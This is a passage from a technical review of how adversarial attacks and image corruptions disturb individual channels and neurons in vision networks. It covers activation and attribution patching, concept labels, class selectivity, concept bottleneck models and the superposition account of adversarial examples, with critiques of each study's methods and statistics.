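\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{attacked}}}{d_{\text{clean}}-d_{\text{attacked}}}
$$

A value of 0 means restoring the channel did nothing, and 1 means it brought back the full clean difference. The best channel for each image scored about 0.2 above the average channel. In one example, the average over all channels was 0.002 and the best channel scored 0.208.

The best channel was rarely the same for different images, and 184 different channels came first across the 256 photographs. When Rathi and Yu attacked one photograph towards 256 different classes, 54 channels came first at least once, and when they attacked 256 photographs towards one class, 87 did. Neither the photograph nor the target class alone determines the best channel. Searching for small groups of connected channels, most with two or three members, raised the average patch effect only to 0.26.

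The statistical test in this work is weak, because the highest of several thousand patch effects will almost always be above zero. The gap between 0.2 and the average is more persuasive. Rerunning the attack on the same photographs from new random starting points would show whether the same channels rank first again.

Nearly all of the best channels were in late layers, with only 2 of the 256 before layer 32. Rathi and Yu infer that the network processes clean and attacked images similarly at first. Their result and the finding that three first-layer channels can ruin a ResNet-20 can both be true of the same network, because a low patch effect in the early layers doesn't show that an attack leaves them undisturbed. Suppose the correct class leads by 3 on a clean image, and an attack on ten early channels lowers the lead by 1 for each, to −7. Copying four attacked channels into the clean run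 lowers the lead to −1, so the answer is wrong. Restoring one clean channel in the attacked run raises the lead to −6, so the answer is still wrong and the patch effect is 0.1. The two experiments also used different networks, and Rathi and Yu did not restore sets of first-layer channels.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states that a successful patch doesn't prove that the patched part is the only cause, nor does a failed patch prove that the part is irrelevant. It recommends combining patching with ablation, new examples and controls that patch unrelated parts.

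### The cost of larger networks

Trying every set of three channels is practical in a layer with 16 channels, but a layer with 512 has about 22 million such sets. Even patching one channel at a time takes about 1.8 million runs for 256 images on a network with 7,000 channels.

Attribution patching is a fast approximation. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the output $y$ with respect to that activation, and adds up the products over the feature map:

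$$
\text{estimated effect}_k=\sum_p (a'_{k,p}-a_{k,p})\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_{k,p}}
$$

In the fog example, the gradients are the weights 0.1 and 3, and the formula gives the exact effects of 0.2 and 0.9. In deeper networks, this approximation can miss channels when a later unit is switched off or, as in the snow example, at its maximum. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends using it to select candidates, then testing the most promising ones with exact patching.

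When exact patching combines three channels from an attacked image with the rest from a clean one, the layer may be in a state that no single image produces. As with ablation, some of the damage could come from this unfamiliar combination of values.

### An attack traced through named channels

None of these experiments shows what the disturbed channels respond to. Bau and colleagues examined both which channels an attack disturbs and what those channels respond to, using the VGG-16 trained on scenes. They had already labelled the channels in its last convolutional layer and ranked them by ablation for each class. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack to alter a photograph of a ski resort so that the network classified it as a bedroom, though it looked the same to a person.

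They then compared the activations of the four most important channels for each of the two classes. The channels for snow, mountains, houses and trees responded less than before. The channels for beds, people's heads and sofas responded more, in parts of the photograph without those objects. Because the channels are labelled, these changes describe the error: the evidence for a ski resort became weaker, and false evidence for a bedroom appeared.

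The same pattern also held across 1,000 attacked images and a variety of target classes. The channels whose peak activation changed most were those most important to the original class and the target class. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that which late-layer channels are most sensitive depends on the attacker's target.

The attack's goal would also partly lead us to expect this. To replace "ski resort" with "bedroom", an attack has to change something that affects those two logits, and the channels already ranked highest by ablation are the ones in this layer that affect them most. Bau and colleagues also compared raw changes in peak activation, which favours channels with large activations. Dividing each change by the channel's normal spread would show how much of the pattern depends on scale.

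They also didn't patch any channels, so the experiment shows that the named channels changed activation but not how much of the error those changes caused. Copying the clean activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree channels into the attacked run would test that directly. If the network still didn't answer "ski resort", the false bed and sofa responses might be enough to keep the answer wrong, and the next step would be to restore those channels too.

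## Testing whether labels and selectivity point to the fragile channels

Bau and colleagues traced how an attack made a network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. They knew which two classes were involved and looked at the channels that mattered for those classes. Someone auditing a network usually doesn't know what will go wrong. They would like to predict from the channels' labels or selectivity scores which channels will fail when images are noisy or altered by an attacker.

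### What counts as a prediction

To predict fragility, researchers have to score the channels before they look at any perturbed image. They could score each channel on clean images by its highest IoU, which measures how well its active region matches a concept, or by its class selectivity index, which measures how strongly it prefers one class. They rank the channels by this score and don't change the ranking afterward. They then perturb a separate set of images, measure each channel's fragility on them, and count how many of the most fragile channels ranked near the top.

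These tests also need a definition of "fragile." In the earlier fog example, channel A's activation changed the most, but channel B contributed more to the change in the logit, so a score that predicts sensitivity could still miss highly vulnerable channels.

Researchers also need to predict in advance whether high or low scores will indicate fragility, because otherwise they could count either result as a success. There are reasonable arguments for both. Coppola and Lee suggest that a vulnerable channel may have learned features that help the network classify but are neither robust nor meaningful. In that case, the channels with the worst labels should be the fragile ones. But a channel with a clear label such as "snow" may be exactly what an attacker needs to suppress.

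Suppose a layer has 512 channels, 51 of which are fragile, and three people each pick 51 channels before anyone knows which are fragile. The first picks at random and can expect to find about 5 of the fragile ones (51 × 51/512). The second picks the channels with the highest IoUs and finds 12. The third picks those with the largest kernel norms and finds 20.

Only about 1 in 500 random picks would include 12 or more, so the labels carry some information about fragility. But they are a worse guide than the kernel norm, which can be calculated quickly from the weights without labelled images. To find out whether the labels add any information to the norm, we could compare channels with similar kernel norms and check whether the better-labelled ones are fragile more often.

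The kernel norm is an obvious baseline because Coppola and Lee found that it correlates with vulnerability in first layers. Mean activity is another baseline because raw sensitivity depends on the scale of a channel's activations, so any score that favours active channels will seem to predict raw sensitivity.

When a test pools channels from several layers, a ranking can appear to predict fragility just by separating the layers. Suppose we pool an early and a late layer of 256 channels each, and 46 of the 51 fragile channels are in the late one. Late layers have more object detectors, so the top 51 channels by IoU might all come from the late layer. Even if they were a random sample of that layer, they would include about 9 fragile channels, nearly twice the 5 or so expected in a random sample from both layers.

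How well any ranking can predict the most fragile channels is limited by how reliably we can measure fragility. Suppose we split the perturbed images into two halves and measure fragility on each. If only 30 of the 51 most fragile channels are the same in both halves, we shouldn't expect to identify 45 of them from a label.

### Concept labels and attacks in a ResNet-152

The closest test of concept labels on convolutional channels comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*. They used PGD to attack the Broden images, which have concepts labeled pixel by pixel, and compared the channels' responses in a ResNet-152. The attack succeeded if the network gave any wrong answer.

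For each channel $k$, they took the mask $M_k$ that Network Dissection uses, which marks the pixels where the channel's activation exceeds its threshold. They defined sensitivity as the average difference between the masks for a clean image $x$ and its attacked version $x'$:

$$
v(k)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert M_k(x)-M_k(x')\big\rVert_2
$$

If the attack changes 400 pixels of the mask, the difference is √400 = 20. Using masks removes the problem that some channels have larger activations than others, but it ignores any change that doesn't cross the threshold. With a threshold of 5, a fall from 12 to 6 leaves the mask unchanged, while a fall from 5.1 to 4.9 changes a pixel.

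Xu and colleagues then took the $N$ most sensitive channels in a layer, added up their interpretability scores, and calculated how often $N$ randomly chosen channels would reach the same total. They did this for six values of $N$ between 10 and 100, in four layers with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels. In most cases the probability was below 0.05, so the most sensitive channels had higher scores than random ones. The link between sensitivity and interpretability was clearer in the two deeper layers. They suggest that the changes an attack makes in shallow layers may be too subtle to show up in this measure.

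A p-value measures how surprising a difference would be if only chance were at work, not how large the difference is. Xu and colleagues report neither the average IoU of the sensitive channels nor a correlation, and with the same difference, p-values shrink as the groups grow. Suppose that in the layer with 2,048 channels, the sensitive channels score 0.4 standard deviations above average, whether we take the top 10 or the top 100. The p-value is about 0.10 for the top 10 and about 0.00002 for the top 100. Xu and colleagues observe that the connection becomes more significant as $N$ increases, but we would expect that even if it doesn't become stronger.

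The comparison between layers has a similar problem, because the top 100 channels are 39% of the smallest layer but only 5% of the largest, so they are more extreme in the deep layer. If sensitivity and interpretability were equally correlated in both layers and roughly normally distributed, the top 100 would exceed the average by about twice as much in the deep layer. Taking the top 5% of every layer would be fairer.

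The interpretability score is also questionable. Network Dissection labels a channel with the concept that gives the highest IoU, but Xu and colleagues averaged the IoU over all concepts because a channel can detect more than one. With Broden's 1,197 concepts, a wheel detector with an IoU of 0.30 for "wheel" and 0 for everything else averages 0.00025, while a channel with an IoU of 0.01 for each of fifty unrelated concepts averages 0.0004. The second channel would count as more interpretable, though no single label fits it. The main result may therefore be as much about channels that overlap with many concepts as about channels with good labels.

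Xu and colleagues also counted the channels whose best concept has an IoU above the usual cut-off of 0.04, and report that most of the 100 most sensitive channels are interpretable. To judge this, we need to know how many of the layer's 2,048 channels pass the cut-off. If 1,600 do, about 78 of every 100 randomly chosen channels will pass, so finding 80 among the 100 most sensitive would be almost no evidence that labels point to sensitive channels. An auditor who picked a labelled channel at random would have a 5% chance (80 of 1,600) of hitting one of the 100 most sensitive, compared with 4.9% (100 of 2,048) when picking from the whole layer.

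The sensitivity and interpretability scores come from the same images and masks, so a property of a channel's mask, such as whether it is spread over many images or concentrated in a few, could affect both. Measuring sensitivity on ImageNet photographs and IoU on Broden would remove this connection.

Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret because, as in the ski resort example, an attack has to change the evidence for a class. In the deep layers of a ResNet-152, much of that evidence is in channels that respond to objects and their parts, which Broden also labels. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, an attack turned a table lamp into a studio couch, and a lamp detector responded less while a sofa detector responded more. In another, an attack turned an airliner into a seashore, and an airplane detector responded less while a beach detector responded more. An early detector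 for blue responded to both images, since the sky and the sea are both blue.

So labelled channels may be sensitive because they affect the network's answer, and ranking channels by ablation might predict sensitivity better than the labels do. Random noise of the same size would be a useful control because it has no target class. If the labelled channels also changed more under noise, their sensitivity would not just reflect the attacker's goal.

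One further experiment comes closer to showing that the chosen channels matter. Xu and colleagues switched off ten channels in the last convolutional layer that were both highly sensitive and clearly labelled, then attacked 1,000 test images:

| Channels switched off | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, 10-step PGD | Accuracy, 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 41.7% | 15.7% |
| 10 random | 77.0% | 40.5% | 14.3% |
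| 10 sensitive and labelled | 75.9% | 60.1% | 33.6% |

The gain over random channels is large, but the researchers had to measure sensitivity to choose these channels, so they didn't identify them from clean images alone. They also didn't try the ten most sensitive channels regardless of label, which might have done just as well.

Two years earlier, in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) had examined the same problem through the labels. For each channel, they looked at the adversarial images that activated it most. In the VGG-16 examples in the 2019 version of the paper, channels that responded to an obvious theme in real photographs also responded to adversarial images of quite different things. Dong and colleagues concluded that such channels don't truly detect objects and only respond to patches that recur in those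 objects.

Their result shows that a good label on clean images doesn't guarantee a stable response. It doesn't show that labelled channels are more fragile than others, because a channel without a clear theme has no label for adversarial images to contradict. The examples also come from the top of a ranking of adversarial images. An attack aimed at "bedroom" is supposed to activate bed detectors, so images without beds are expected there.

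### Networks trained to be more or less selective

Class selectivity is another possible warning sign. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that raises or lowers the average selectivity of a network's channels, and measured accuracy on clean images. They used the same term in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020, revised 2021) to test the effect on perturbed images.

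They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. For each strength of the term, they trained 20 copies of each of the two smaller networks and 5 of ResNet-50, starting from different random weights so that the result didn't depend on one lucky run. They tested the networks on corrupted versions of both image sets and averaged the results over all corruption types and severities.

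Lower selectivity made the networks more robust to corruption. The ResNet-18 correctly classified 13.5% of corrupted Tiny ImageNet images after ordinary training and 17% with the best penalty on selectivity. Accuracy improved for all 15 corruption types in the ResNet-18, 14 of 15 in the ResNet-50 and 14 of 19 in the ResNet-20. Rewarding selectivity either made no difference or reduced robustness.

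Networks that are more accurate on clean images are usually more accurate on corrupted ones, and a mild penalty on selectivity had raised clean accuracy in the earlier experiments. Leavitt and Morcos therefore also divided each network's corrupted accuracy by its clean accuracy. In an earlier workshop paper, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, this ratio improved for 12 of the 15 corruption types in the ResNet-18 and 15 of 19 in the ResNet-20, so higher clean accuracy explains only part of the gain in corrupted accuracy.

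The ratio is misleading for networks with very high selectivity, though. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, so guessing is right 0.5% of the time. A network with 2% accuracy on clean images and 1% on corrupted ones would have a ratio of 0.5, higher than the 0.3 of a network that falls from 50% to 15%, because its accuracy was already close to chance and couldn't fall much further. Leavitt and Morcos give this as the likely reason their most selective networks seem robust by this measure.

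Adversarial attacks gave the opposite result. Under both FGSM and PGD, networks trained to be less selective lost more accuracy than more selective ones as the perturbation grew. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the abstract and figures support the direction given here.) With very small perturbations, differences in clean accuracy hid the effect.

The PGD attack may have been weak. It used steps of 0.0001, so even 40 steps could change a pixel value by at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about one brightness level, while the attack was allowed 16. FGSM can make the full 16-level change, but it is usually weaker than a PGD attack that can do the same. Leavitt and Morcos did check whether the selective networks resisted the attacks only because their gradients were not useful for finding adversarial changes, and found that this couldn't fully explain their robustness.

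The link also held in reverse. Training on PGD images raised average selectivity, and stronger attacks raised it more. AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of altered images to prepare it for corruptions, lowered selectivity about as much as a weak penalty would. Changing selectivity made hardly any difference on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that many networks misclassify.

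### Why selectivity could help in one case and hurt in the other

The difference between random and aligned disturbances, which we saw with the edge kernel, may be part of the answer. Suppose a class score is the average of 100 channels, and a perturbation moves each of them by an amount $d$. If the signs are random, the average moves by about $0.1d$. If an attacker can choose the signs, it moves by $d$. With a single channel, the score moves by $d$ in both cases. Spreading class information over more channels therefore reduces the effect of noise but not of an attack.

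This doesn't explain why less selective networks were more vulnerable to attacks. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the reason in the gradients, first measuring the input-output Jacobian, a table of how quickly each output changes with each pixel value. The Jacobian was smaller overall in more selective networks, so a small change to the image tended to change their output less.

A small Jacobian is not enough to show that a network is robust. Halving all of a network's logits would halve their Jacobian values in the table, but every prediction would stay the same and every successful attack would still succeed. Accuracy under attack is better evidence of robustness, and the Jacobian may explain that accuracy.

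They next measured how easily each channel can be moved on different images. For each channel $u$, they calculated the size of the gradient of its activation with respect to the pixels on every image, then divided the standard deviation of these sizes by their mean:

$$
CV_u=\frac{\sigma_u}{\mu_u}
$$

A channel whose gradient has size 1 on each of four images has a mean of 1 and a $CV_u$ of 0. Another channel, with a gradient of size 4 on one image and 0 on the other three, also has a mean of 1, but its $CV_u$ is 1.73. An attacker can use the first channel on all four images but the second on only one.

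Channels in more selective networks had gradients that varied more from image to image and from channel to channel, though the channel-to-channel result was less consistent in the later layers of the ResNet-18. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that an attacker can rely on the channels of a less selective network more consistently, which helps the attack.

Their other explanation concerns dimensionality, or how many independent ways a layer's activations vary. The activations of three channels have one dimension if the channels always rise and fall together in fixed proportions, and three if each channel varies on its own. Leavitt and Morcos estimated a layer's dimensionality with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. They counted how many directions it takes to account for 95% of the variation, and did the same for the differences between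 clean and perturbed activations.

Less selective networks had higher dimensionality in the early layers of the ResNet-18 and throughout the ResNet-20. Perturbations also changed their activations along more directions, and in early layers attacks did this much more than corruptions. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that an attack targets the directions that affect the answer, while a corruption spreads much of its effect over directions that don't. But counting directions can't show which of them affect the logits. Researchers could test this explanation by keeping only the part of the activation change that lies along a few chosen directions and checking whether the network still gives the wrong answer.

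### From whole networks to single channels

The experiment compares whole networks with different average selectivities and doesn't rank the channels within one network. Its results therefore don't justify looking for failures in the most selective channels when the images are noisy, or in the least selective ones when someone is attacking the network.

An invented example shows how the two comparisons could disagree. The last column gives how far fog shifts each channel, in standard deviations:

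| Network | Channel | Selectivity | Shift under fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less selective | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Less selective | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| More selective | 1 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| More selective | 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The more selective network shifts twice as much on average, but within each network the more selective channel shifts less. An auditor who relied on the comparison between networks to find the fragile channel would therefore pick the wrong one in both.

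The training term may also change more than selectivity. It acts on every convolutional layer throughout training, so it could affect activation size, prediction confidence or how much the network relies on texture, any of which could influence robustness.

Leavitt and Morcos calculated both a selectivity index and an input gradient for each channel, which is most of what a test of single channels would need. Dividing each gradient by the normal spread of its channel's activations, then correlating the result with selectivity within each layer, would show whether small changes to the image affect selective channels more or less than others. Testing whether selective channels also contribute more to changes in the network's output would require patching.

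### Concept scores under corruption

*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) measures fragility for each concept separately. It examines classifiers that first convert an image into scores for a list of concepts and then predict the class from those scores alone, so a person can see which concepts led to each prediction.

All three models in the study start from CLIP's image encoder, which turns a picture into 512 numbers. Label-free CBM and Post-hoc CBM each use 4,589 word-based concepts for ImageNet. DCBM cuts objects and fragments out of training images, groups similar ones, and uses a representative crop from each of 2,048 groups as a concept. The researchers tested the models on ImageNet and on CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species.

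They used ten types of corruption at five severities. Four types came from the standard benchmark, and the other six imitated sensor faults such as dead pixels and missing lines. For each concept $k$, they averaged the absolute change in its score $a_k$ over all corruption types, severities and images. With $x_{f,s}$ for image $x$ after corruption $f$ at severity $s$, the result is

$$
d_k=\operatorname*{mean}_{x,\,f,\,s}\ \big|a_k(x_{f,s})-a_k(x)\big|
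$$

This measures sensitivity. In all three models, most concepts shifted by similar amounts and a minority shifted much more. In DCBM the most common shift was about 0.05, and the largest were around 0.12.

Small shifts can have large effects because the models standardize the scores, subtracting each concept's mean on clean images and dividing by its standard deviation. DCBM's standard deviations are tiny. For one photograph of a cockatoo, missing pixels lowered the activation of the top concept from 0.00066 to 0.00058. With a standard deviation of about 0.00003, the standardized value fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model classified the bird as an American egret. Batch normalization can amplify a shift in a convolutional channel in the same way. Such changes don't always cause errors, since motion blur also reordered the concepts for this photograph and the model still classified it as a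 cockatoo.

To check that the ranking by $d_k$ is useful, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues estimated it on training images, removed the concepts that shifted most, and retrained the final layer on clean images. They compared the result with the original model and with models that kept a random set of concepts of the same size. The table gives accuracy on corrupted test images at the middle severity, with gains in percentage points:

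| Model and images | Concepts kept | Original accuracy | Gain over original | Gain over random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM, ImageNet | 1,200 of 2,048 | 45.1% | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Label-free CBM, ImageNet | 3,600 of 4,589 | 53.2% | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Post-hoc CBM, ImageNet | 3,600 of 4,589 | 49.7% | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| DCBM, CUB | 256 of 1,024 | 35.1% | 9.5 | 11.2 |
| Label-free CBM, CUB | 206 of 329 | 39.7% | 3.2 | 4.4 |
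| Post-hoc CBM, CUB | 84 of 112 | 50.8% | 1.8 | 3.9 |

A random set of concepts never beat the original model, so the gains come from the choice of concepts. The gains are small on ImageNet, which suggests that the remaining concepts also shift too much or that the encoder has already lost some of the information.

### One ranking for every corruption?

If the same concepts were fragile under every corruption, one test with noise would be enough to find them. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues say that the ranking of concepts by fragility is largely the same across corruption types. When they left one type out of the average, the ranking on ImageNet hardly changed (correlation of at least 0.99).

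That figure is inflated because the two averages share nine of their ten corruption types. A ranking from one corruption type correlated with the full average at only 0.65 to 0.71. If all ten rankings were about equally similar to one another, any two would correlate at roughly 0.4. In that case, a concept that is fragile under noise would be more likely than usual to be fragile under fog, but with many exceptions.

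The better evidence for a shared ranking is that it still helped with a corruption type that wasn't used to make it. When the researchers chose the concepts using nine corruption types and tested on the tenth, DCBM's average accuracy was 46.3% on ImageNet, compared with 45.1% for the original model, and 44.1% on CUB, compared with 35.1%. The other models also still improved.

*Suppress and Diversify (2026)* supports a similar conclusion. It divides network features into robust and non-robust ones and finds that they are distributed similarly for all 15 standard corruption types. For every type, keeping the robust pathways also improved robustness more than keeping the others did. However, two corruptions could produce similar distributions while affecting different features, so comparing the features themselves would be more informative.

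These results suggest a harder baseline for labels. Noisy images are easy to create, so an auditor can measure which channels noise disturbs and use that list to predict which ones fog will disturb. To be worth using, a label would have to predict better than this list, even if it already beats the kernel norm.

### A property that did predict fragility

In DCBM, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues noticed that the steadiest concepts came from large, sharp crops of whole objects, while the most fragile ones came from small, thin fragments. CLIP resizes each crop so that its shorter side is 224 pixels. About half of DCBM's concepts come from crops smaller than this, which CLIP enlarges, and a crop only 16 pixels wide becomes very blurred. The length of the shorter side correlated with $d_k$ at −0.56. This length is known when the model is built, before any image is corrupted, so the prediction uses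 only clean data.

To test whether low resolution causes the fragility, the researchers shrank the crops behind some of the steadiest concepts to 16 pixels and recalculated the concept vectors. The typical shift rose from 0.044 to 0.106. Recalculating from unchanged crops made no difference. The correlation was strong for noise and blur but weak for corruptions that cover or remove parts of the image.

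Crop size was also a strong baseline. When the researchers kept only 200 concepts, choosing them by $d_k$ gave 4.7 points more accuracy on corrupted images than choosing at random. Choosing those with the largest crops gave 2.5 points over random choice, about half that gain, without using any corrupted images. Comparing $d_k$ only with random choice would therefore have credited the whole gain to measuring the concepts' stability.

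The two rankings still kept mostly different concepts. For sets of 400 and 800 concepts, the overlap (concepts in both sets divided by concepts in at least one) was between 0.13 and 0.36. Random sets would give 0.11 for 400 concepts and 0.24 for 800. When the researchers removed the part of $d_k$ that crop size could explain, ranking by the remainder still beat random choice by 3.1 points.

None of this shows that fragment detectors are the fragile channels of a convolutional network. A concept score in these models is a weighted sum of CLIP's outputs, with weights that the designers choose from a crop, a word or a set of labelled photographs. A convolutional channel gets its weights from training, and its output feeds thousands of later weights that were trained with it. The encoder in this study is also a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them together,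 so it has no stacks of convolutional feature maps.

The finding suggests an experiment on real channels. Researchers could sort the channels of a ResNet by whether their labels name whole objects, parts or textures, and compare how much noise and blur change the activations in each group. They would have to compare channels within the same layer, so that depth doesn't account for any difference.

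### Neurons that respond to the noise itself

*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (Singh and Krishna, November 2026) runs nearly the whole prediction test, but on a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network. The test uses radar images of the ground, which have a grainy disturbance called speckle. The transformer, SARMAE, learns by filling in hidden parts of radar images. Its neurons are units in the fully connected layers of its 12 blocks, with 3,072 in each block.

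They created artificial scenes so that they knew the noise-free image, then multiplied the brightness by random values to imitate speckle. They scored the model by the correlation between the hidden pixels it filled in and the true ones. Restoring a neuron means giving it the activation it had on the clean scene, as in the patching experiments on InceptionV1. If speckle lowers the correlation from 0.80 to 0.50 and restoring some neurons raises it to 0.62, the recovery is 0.12 of the lost 0.30, or 40%.

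Restoring the neurons that respond specifically to speckle, the obvious candidates, made the result slightly worse. Singh and Krishna found 38 neurons that preferred speckle to similar patterns, and 36 of them still did when parts of the image were hidden. These neurons are selective for a type of noise, unlike the class-selective neurons that Leavitt and Morcos studied. Restoring the 36 gave a recovery of −2.5%.

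Restoring a different group of 64 neurons in the first block recovered 44.1% of the loss on new scenes. The researchers had chosen these by attribution, the same gradient-based estimate as in attribution patching. They also compared several ways of choosing 64 neurons from this block:

| How the 64 neurons were chosen | Recovery on new scenes |
|---|---|
| Attribution | 44.7% |
| Largest change in activation | 29.1% |
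| At random, three sets | 0.2% to 5.1% |

Choosing by sensitivity is far better than chance, but it misses a third of what attribution finds. This agrees with the fog example.

Only three of the 36 speckle-selective neurons are in the first block, where restoring neurons works best. To test whether this explained their failure, Singh and Krishna compared the methods again in deeper blocks, using the same number of neurons for each. Attribution recovered 18.8% and selectivity −3.1%, so the selective neurons were poor choices even there.

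The researchers also checked whether the 64 neurons helped only because the changes to them were large. They gave the same neurons clean activations from a different scene, scaled so that the changes were equally large. This made the result worse, with a recovery of −20.2%, so the neurons evidently carry information about the particular scene. When they restored the 64 neurons but kept the 36 speckle-selective ones at their noisy values, 96.5% of the improvement remained.

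The selective neurons' responses help explain this. Speckle produces an uneven spread of brightness values, with a long tail of dark pixels. When Singh and Krishna gave another pattern the same brightness values in a different arrangement, 37 of the 38 neurons still responded strongly. These neurons seem to detect that speckle is present, and correcting them doesn't restore the shapes it hides. A label such as "speckle" would therefore describe them well but be a poor guide to where the model loses information.

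The best place to intervene also varied. In a similar model trained on ordinary photographs, it was the third block instead of the first. When SARMAE classified types of land cover, restoring the 64 neurons gave no clear benefit, and only restoring the entire first layer of this kind helped. A list of fragile neurons from one task may therefore not apply to another.

Attribution needs pairs of clean and noisy images, so it can't predict which channels are fragile from clean images alone. But the same design would be easy to apply to a convolutional network. Researchers could select equal-sized groups of channels from one ResNet layer, one group each by IoU, class selectivity, kernel norm and mean activity. They could then restore each group on corrupted and attacked images not used in the selection, and compare the recovery with that of random groups. A group selected by attribution would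 show roughly how much recovery was possible.

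## Whether overlapping features explain adversarial errors

Concept labels and selectivity scores describe one channel at a time, so they are most useful if errors start in particular channels. Adversarial errors may instead come from overlap between features. If a network stores features in overlapping directions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, an attacker can change many features slightly so that the effects add up on one feature that decides the answer, even if no channel is especially weak.

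### How small overlaps add up

Suppose a layer with 100 channels stores 101 features. Each of the first 100 features activates a different channel. The last feature, the target, has a direction with a value of 0.1 in every channel. To read the target, a later unit multiplies every activation by 0.1 and adds the products. If the target has a strength of 1, every channel has an activation of 0.1 and the reading is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

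If only one of the other features is present, also with a strength of 1, the reading is 0.1, which is the overlap between that feature and the target. An ordinary image might contain three of the other features, which gives a false reading of 0.3. The unit can subtract 0.3 and apply a ReLU, so that it outputs 0.

Now suppose an attacker starts from an image with none of these features and raises each of the 100 by 0.05. Each one adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 to the reading, and together they add 0.5. After the subtraction, the unit outputs 0.2, as if the image contained some of the target. In general, if feature $i$ changes by $\delta_i$ and its direction is $f_i$, the reading of target $t$ changes by

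$$
\Delta_t=\delta_t+\sum_{i\ne t}\delta_i\,\langle f_i,f_t\rangle
$$

Random noise also moves all 100 features, but it raises some and lowers others at random, so the total is typically 0.005 × √100 = 0.05, which the subtraction removes. If the overlaps have different signs, the attacker raises the features with positive overlaps and lowers those with negative ones, so every term still adds to the reading.

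How much the overlaps help an attacker depends on what limits the attack. If no feature may change by more than 0.05, changing the target alone adds 0.05, while changing the other 100 adds 0.5, ten times as much. If the limit instead applies to the square root of the sum of squared changes, changing those 100 features by 0.05 each requires a limit of 0.5. Under that limit, changing only the target also adds 0.5, and the best combination of changes adds 0.71, so the overlaps increase the damage by only about 41%.

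Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the damage also grows from layer to layer, because the false activations in one layer are inputs to the next, where they can interfere with more features.

This is the same arithmetic as in the edge kernel example, where aligned changes added up and random ones mostly cancelled. The output of a dog detector that adds up 100 real signs of a dog would be just as easy to change, even without superposition. The arithmetic alone can't establish the superposition account's more specific claim that attacks work through features unrelated to the target.

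### Toy models with known features

The clearest evidence comes from small networks whose features the researchers chose themselves. In the toy models that introduced the superposition hypothesis in 2022, a network is trained to compress a list of features into fewer hidden units and then reconstruct the list. When each feature is rarely present, the network learns to store more features than it has units. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that the toy models' vulnerability to adversarial attack more than tripled as superposition formed, with perturbations limited to a tenth of the average input size.

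Gorton and Lewis extended this experiment with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 models, varying how often each feature appeared in the data, from always to 10% of the time. To measure superposition, they estimated how many features each model stored per hidden unit, so 30 fully stored features in 20 units would give 1.5. The correlation between features per unit and vulnerability to the attack used in the 2022 experiment was about 0.99.

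Changing how often features occur also changes the data on which the attack is tested, so the correlation might have another cause. Gorton and Lewis expected any such bias to work against their result, because an attack has fewer active units to exploit when features are rare. They also tested the reverse by training the models on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. This made the models more robust and reduced the number of features per unit, even though features were equally common in the underlying data. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one.

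The amount of superposition doesn't fully explain vulnerability. Vulnerability dipped when the models stored features in pairs with opposite directions, possibly because each feature then overlaps with only one other, so small effects from many features can't add up. The adversarially trained models were often more robust than expected from their number of features per unit. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others.

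### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested whether the arrangement predicts the attack. In their synthetic task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. They could therefore recompute the right answer after every perturbation and count an attack as successful only if the network's answer changed while the right answer stayed the same.

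The network compresses the input with a matrix $W_e$ and then computes a logit for each class $c$ with a list of weights $w_c$. To raise the logit of class $t$ relative to class $s$ as much as possible for a perturbation of a given length, an attacker should choose

$$
\delta\ \propto\ W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)
$$

The trained networks stored the evidence for each class in a direction close to that class's weights. The attack should therefore change the evidence for every class $c$ in proportion to $w_c\cdot(w_t-w_s)$, including classes other than $s$ and $t$.

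Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with three classes in two dimensions. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0) and class 2 has (0, 1), so an attack from class 1 to class 2 pushes along (−1, 1). If class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), its dot product with the push is 0, and the attack does not change the evidence for class 3. If class 3 has the direction (0.71, −0.71), the dot product is −1.41, so the attack lowers the evidence for class 3 by more than it changes the evidence for class 1 or class 2.

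PGD found perturbations close to the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with 0 for random perturbations. This match is limited evidence for superposition, because PGD follows gradients and, in a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two logits. PGD should therefore match the formula whether or not the classes overlap. Shi and colleagues also caution that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

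The experiments that changed the amount of superposition are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In a separate test, the researchers varied the number of classes per dimension and measured accuracy under attack:

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
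|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
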